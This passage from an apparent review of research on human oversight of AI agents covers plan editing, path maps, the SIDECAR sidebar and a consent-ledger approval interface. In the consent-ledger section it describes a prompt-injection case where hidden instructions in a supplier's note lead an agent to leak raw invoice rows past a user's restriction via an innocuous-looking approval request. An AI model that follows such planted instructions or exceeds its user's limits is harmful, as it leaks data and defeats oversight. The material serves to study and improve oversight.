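The score for plans is weak because the researchers asked about the outcome but marked the answer against the quality of the plan. With full automation, the flawed credit card plan gave a correct result 78% of the time, but anyone who trusted it scored 0. Anyone who trusted the perfect trip plan scored 1, although it led to a wrong result 94% of the time.

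The execution score avoids this problem because it is based on the actual result. It was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups, after the researchers excluded plans that users had made worse. In the fully automatic group, a person who trusted every result would have scored 0.54, so people noticed some failures once they saw what the agent had done. But people who had edited the plan or checked the actions were no better at this than those who had only watched. With full automation, more than half of the participants trusted a trip that didn't match the request.

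These results don't support the idea that editing makes people better judges or that it gave them a false sense of security. Participants who could edit the plan were less confident in it than those who couldn't, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They seem to have become less sure overall without learning which outputs to doubt.

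Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But participants often changed the wrong thing, or left a flaw alone because the plan seemed fine. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, and checking actions took more effort. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour.

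GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and many of its failures would be rare today. Of 717 runs that started from a perfect plan, 235 went wrong, almost half of them because the model could not produce a valid action. With a newer agent, unguided editing might therefore help even less. The participants' difficulty in spotting a plausible flaw is more likely to hold today, since newer models write plans that look at least as convincing.

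He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest two changes they did not test. A tool could show the action it expects to take beside each step of the plan, so a user who had asked for two transactions would see if it was going to make only one. It could also run the whole task in simulation first, then let her decide whether to change the plan, the actions or neither.

### How a little control can raise trust

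Some people have the opposite problem and reject a system that would help them, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people used an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Suppose a hospital manager forecasts the number of patients each day and is wrong by 20 on average. A program is wrong by only 12, but she stopped using it after seeing it fail badly once. Her hospital then lets her adjust the program's forecast by up to 3 patients, and this small amount of control is enough for her to agree to use it. Even if every adjustment goes in the wrong direction, her average error will be at most 15, which is still lower than when she forecast on her own.

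Now suppose the program is wrong by 30 on average. If the same offer persuades her to use it, her average error will be at least 27, which is worse than if she had forecast alone. In both cases, she became more willing to use the program because she could change its forecasts, though she had learned nothing about how accurate they were. The permission therefore helps people who would otherwise reject a good system, but harms them if the system is bad.

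The limit of three patients lets her adjust a forecast enough to feel that it is her own, but not enough to correct a large error. Similarly, a researcher who corrects two cells in an agent's table may come to regard the table as her work and accept the other 58 cells without reading them. Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts, so applying their findings to agents is an inference.

The plan-editing experiment doesn't contradict their finding, because its participants had to use the agent and could not show aversion by refusing it. Most also trusted the plans from the start. Giving control to people who already accept 87% of flawed plans can't reduce their distrust much, and they need help finding the flaws instead.

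### Showing the paths an agent did not take

With an editing tool, users have to decide for themselves where to look. Other designs point them to something worth examining, which should make checking quicker or more likely to succeed. These designs have to be selective, because more text can do harm. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which long reasoning traces impaired people's performance and left them poor judges of how well they had done.

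*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents' choices that are reasonable but may not suit the user. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the price for residents. The teacher checks this price against the website but still pays a surcharge at the door. No step contains an obvious mistake, so to catch the problem she would have to think of asking whether all the children are residents, which the agent never asked her.

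An Agentic Path Map shows alternative choices and the results they would have led to. Researchers tested it by giving 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions about data: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, whose results ranged from negative to positive depending on choices such as the statistical model.

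Participants first stated what they believed. For one question they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or the lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine, in a chart of the choices behind each. Finally, they stated their belief again. The researchers measured how far an extreme result had pulled them:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (result shown − first belief)

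If a person starts at 0, sees a result of 2 and ends at 1, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the result, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people put on extreme results by 0.28, with an uncertainty interval from 0.15 to 0.41. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. But the ranges of answers they considered plausible were only slightly wider, and that difference could be due to chance.

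People took about 138 seconds longer to review the material with the extra views. On a nine-point scale, they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more burdensome. Nine analyses did not clearly work better than three. Each extra path also needs its own model calls, as a branch does, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure this extra computation.

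The experiment probably shows the benefit at its largest, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. An agent that chose a typical analysis would mislead people less. "Over-reliance" may also be too harsh a term, since it isn't unreasonable to move towards the only evidence on the screen. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing some very large and very small weights.

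Even so, the study suggests why an editing tool alone may not be enough. When asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative variable or model. People can't replace an assumption with a better one if they can't think of an alternative. In the earlier review of insomnia trials, a map might show that the dropout rate rises when the system includes trials that ended early.

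Participants could open the details of each analysis but not edit its choices, although some wanted to switch individual choices on and off. With that option, users could keep changing an analysis until it supported what they already believed. Even without it, one participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and two worried that people could use the display to hunt for a result they liked.

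### Pointing out decisions while the agent works

A path map appears after the agent has finished. Pu and colleagues studied oversight during the run, when a person could still stop it. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run because the agent was looking in the wrong folder.

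Mostly, though, participants found the agent's trace, the running record of its reasoning and actions, hard to follow and felt that watching it was a waste of time. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Eleven of the 12 sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants couldn't tell whether a run would take seconds or an hour, so they kept checking whether it had finished or needed their input. Some people who appear to be supervising an agent may therefore be looking at text they don't understand or doing something else.

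The researchers built SIDECAR, a chat that sits next to the agent. A second model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user's request did not specify. For a tool that organises shared dinners, for example, it might point out the formula the agent has chosen for the number of dishes. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions without interrupting the agent.

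Sixteen people each did one task with SIDECAR and one without it. Half made short videos and the other half built small web tools. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute.

| | Without SIDECAR | With SIDECAR |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling of involvement in the agent's work (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
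| Mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With SIDECAR, six participants discovered unwanted decisions during a run instead of after it. One realised from the list what kind of game the agent was building and was able to step in. Without SIDECAR, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared.

The main drawback was the demand on people's attention. The waits were no longer than before, but people now worked during them, and some felt that new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last ones. One designer received questions about an algorithm when she cared about spacing and fonts. Whether a pointer is useful depends on what the user is able and willing to judge.

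The study did not measure over-reliance. Participants could stay on the page without checking the decisions, and the study didn't count how many bad decisions they missed or compare the quality of what they made. People could also leave the list unread, just as they do the code. Many participants said they paid more attention to SIDECAR than to the code, and a model that writes the list may leave out the most important decision.

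SIDECAR doesn't let people edit the agent's intermediate outputs, so a user who objects to a decision has to send the agent a new prompt. The researchers chose this deliberately, and participants liked having somewhere to think without accidentally changing their work. An edit button beside each decision would allow more precise changes, but it might leave users less free to think without that risk.

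### Showing what an action would complete

Agents often ask for approval one action at a time, and an action can look harmless even when the steps that led to it do not. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

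The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests. A conventional prompt briefly described the action. A more detailed one added the exact file, recipient and other settings. A log also quoted the user's original restriction and listed every earlier event in chronological order. The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events in one statement. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rule.

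Eighty volunteers each used one interface and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
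| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The fairest way to test arranging it by consequence is to compare the ledger with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the difference could be zero. The gain in speed, about five seconds per decision, was a little clearer.

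The ledger did not help people catch the violations that seem to need it most. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files. A diagram of the links might explain it better.

People also refused more legitimate requests as they received more information. This matters more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the study. If the study's rates held in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 70 of them unsafe, the ledger would prevent about 22 more unsafe approvals than the conventional prompt but cause about 54 more refusals of legitimate requests. Based on the median decision times, it would also add nearly five hours in total, or about 13 minutes for each additional unsafe approval prevented.

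That trade-off is worthwhile if an unsafe approval would leak a company's invoices, but not if it would misplace a draft. The rates would probably change too, because people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop reading the ledger, as they do with other familiar prompts.

Every statement that participants saw was correct. In practice, software has to work out the consequence, and a confident but wrong statement could mislead people more than a plain log. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the ledger detected 89% of violations. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block suspicious actions without asking anyone, the number of malicious runs in which one small agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 of 120 to 100. Automatic blocking may therefore do more than a better prompt for rules that software can check.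 People could then focus on the cases that the software can't decide.

Participants in the study could only approve or deny. Neither option suits the user in the invoice example, because the auditor still needs the totals. The user would do better to delete the raw rows from report.csv and approve the corrected file. An interface that explains where the rows came from could make that edit easy to find, but the study did not test this.

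### Questions that make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions can also help. These are features that make it harder to accept an output without thinking, for example by asking a person for her own answer before showing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Their study looked at decisions made with advice, not at plans or tables that people edit.

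The wording of the question probably matters. In the plan-editing experiment, people who checked actions had to click a button before each one, and this did not improve their calibration. People can click "proceed" or answer "Have you checked this row?" without reading anything, but they have to open the paper to answer "How many participants started this trial?"

A question that requires real work can also use up the time that the agent saved. If the researcher needs three minutes to find each number and her table has 60 cells, answering for all of them would take three hours. The tool could ask about six cells instead, which would take 18 minutes. But if three of the 60 cells are wrong and the tool picks six at random, the chance that it picks even one of the wrong ones is

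1 − (54 × 53 × 52) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 28%

Questions are therefore more useful when the tool detects a possible error, such as a paper that gives different participant counts in its abstract and its methods. The tool should hide its own number until the user has answered, or she may just look for the figure that matches it. If the two numbers differ, she can check the paper again and correct the cell by hand.

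This would combine a pointer, a forced question and a direct edit, and the combination needs its own test because faster checking can have side effects. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study of agent traces, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface helped people find errors more quickly but also increased their false confidence. Researchers could plant errors and vary both the editing and the questions to test whether editing helps only when a question has first led people to the right cell.
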